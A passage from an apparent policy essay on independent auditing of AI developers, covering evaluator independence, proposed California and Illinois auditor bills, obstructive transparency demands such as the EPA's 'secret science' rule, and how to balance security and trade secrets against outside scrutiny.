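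Evaluators may also have access but no real say in the evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In one joint exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks about fraud and phishing, translated data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. There is no record that they ran any of the models. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access were never more than partially independent.

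Adan and colleagues conclude that evaluators need control over priorities, methods, publication and whether the work continues. By this standard, an evaluator inside OpenAI is less independent than the word "embedded" suggests, because the company can decline to invite it back. The study had a small sample and relied on published documents, which may leave out informal influence. But its questions apply as much to a well-funded evaluator in San Francisco as to one in Nairobi.

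Evaluators need access to test most claims about closed models, and a sceptic who dismissed it would have no way to check those claims. Because access only makes evidence possible, readers also need to know what the evaluators did with it and what result would have changed their conclusion.

### Rules for auditors

If the public has to rely on auditors, somebody has to check the auditors. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address this need. The two California bills, both introduced in 2025, took quite different approaches.

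As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Each would have had to submit a plan for auditing developers and managing risks, and to report every year. The attorney general could withdraw approval from any organisation that lost its independence. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. This would have encouraged developers to invite auditors in, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, a practice that Brundage and colleagues want to prevent with standard terms of engagement.

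AB 1405 focused on auditors. It would require them to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and the agency would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. A public register could expose an auditor with a bad record, but it would not by itself make an unwilling company admit an auditor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and urge research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the company. These measures would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

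### When demands for openness obstruct

Demands for data can also stop people from acting on good evidence, and some were designed to do so. In a 1996 memo about regulators' use of science on second-hand smoke, the lawyer Christopher Horner advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds to campaign for general rules on how agencies handle science, because the company had little hope of winning an argument about smoke itself.

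In 2018 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, proposed a rule to end what he called "secret science". For major regulations, the agency would rely on key studies of pollution and health only if their data were public enough for others to validate the results, though its head could grant exemptions. Supporters argued that people who have to pay for expensive regulations should be able to check the evidence behind them. They also pointed out that other researchers had failed to reproduce many published findings, especially in psychology and medicine. Both are good reasons, and they resemble those of the requesters in the climate dispute.

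The proposal nevertheless treated withheld data as proof of error. When researchers promise participants confidentiality in sound and unsound health studies alike, withholding the data is not evidence against any of those studies. The agency could still have had to set them all aside. The Six Cities study was an obvious candidate for exclusion, even though an independent team had already checked it.

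The EPA softened the rule before issuing it in January 2021, which made it much easier to defend. Under the final version, the agency would give more weight to studies with available data instead of excluding the rest, and it would accept restricted access in some cases. A federal judge in Montana struck the rule down within a month because the agency had wrongly issued it as a procedural rule that could take effect at once. The judge did not decide whether it was good science policy.

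In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science". It directed agencies to use science that is reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest, and to publish the data and models behind influential findings where the law allowed. According to the order, irreproducible results and agencies' misleading use of science had damaged public trust. Although few scientists would object to most of these requirements, thousands signed an open letter against the order, largely because it put political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations. Those appointees could demand more openness from researchers whose findings they disliked than from others.

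One way to tell an obstructive demand from an honest one is to offer a check that protects whatever the claimant has good reason to keep secret. Someone who wants to know whether the air pollution study is right should at least be interested in a confidential re-analysis by a team acceptable to both sides. Rejecting every check short of full publication may be principled, but it will also delay any action for as long as the data stay private. By this test, the request for the Climatic Research Unit's station list was honest enough, because it was easy to meet and threatened nobody's privacy.

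The consequences of doubt also differ between pollution and AI. An agency that disregards a sound pollution study because the data are private leaves people breathing dirty air, whereas a regulator that disregards a developer's safety claim because outsiders could not test it delays a model or restricts its use. That can do harm too, since the model might have been useful, but the harm falls mostly on the company that chose to withhold the evidence. The obstruction argument is therefore a weaker defence for AI developers than for epidemiologists, though a competitor or a hostile official could still misuse a demand for access.

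### Security and trade secrets

Security is the best reason for keeping some AI evidence private. Published instructions for getting past a model's filters could help a criminal within a day, and nobody can take them back. Trade secrets deserve less weight, because a company that hides its training methods is protecting its own income, whereas the Harvard team was keeping a promise to people who had trusted it with their medical histories. Some commercial secrecy still benefits the public, because companies would invest less in research, including safety research, if competitors could copy all of it.

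Neither reason justifies excluding qualified outsiders entirely. Besides the non-disclosure agreements and reading rooms already in use, Charnock and colleagues suggest automatically logging every file an evaluator opens and dividing the work so that no single person sees everything. Brundage and colleagues propose having AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share directly. METR's experience in the Hugging Face investigation is a reason to be careful with that idea, since an AI assistant made mistakes there and may have been biased.

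Confidential re-analysis therefore addresses both concerns better than publication does, and held-out tests address the narrower problem of keeping questions secret. The remaining difficulty is deciding what to tell the public afterwards. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, receives the full report.

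Companies could often publish something informative in place of redacted text without revealing the secret. For example, Anthropic redacted its exact estimate of computing power, but its argument that Opus 4 was safe depended only on the increase being too small to suggest a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic could have stated an upper limit and let METR confirm that the estimate was below it. Competitors would have learned little, and readers would have had the fact they needed, provided that someone had first checked the estimate against Anthropic's computing records.
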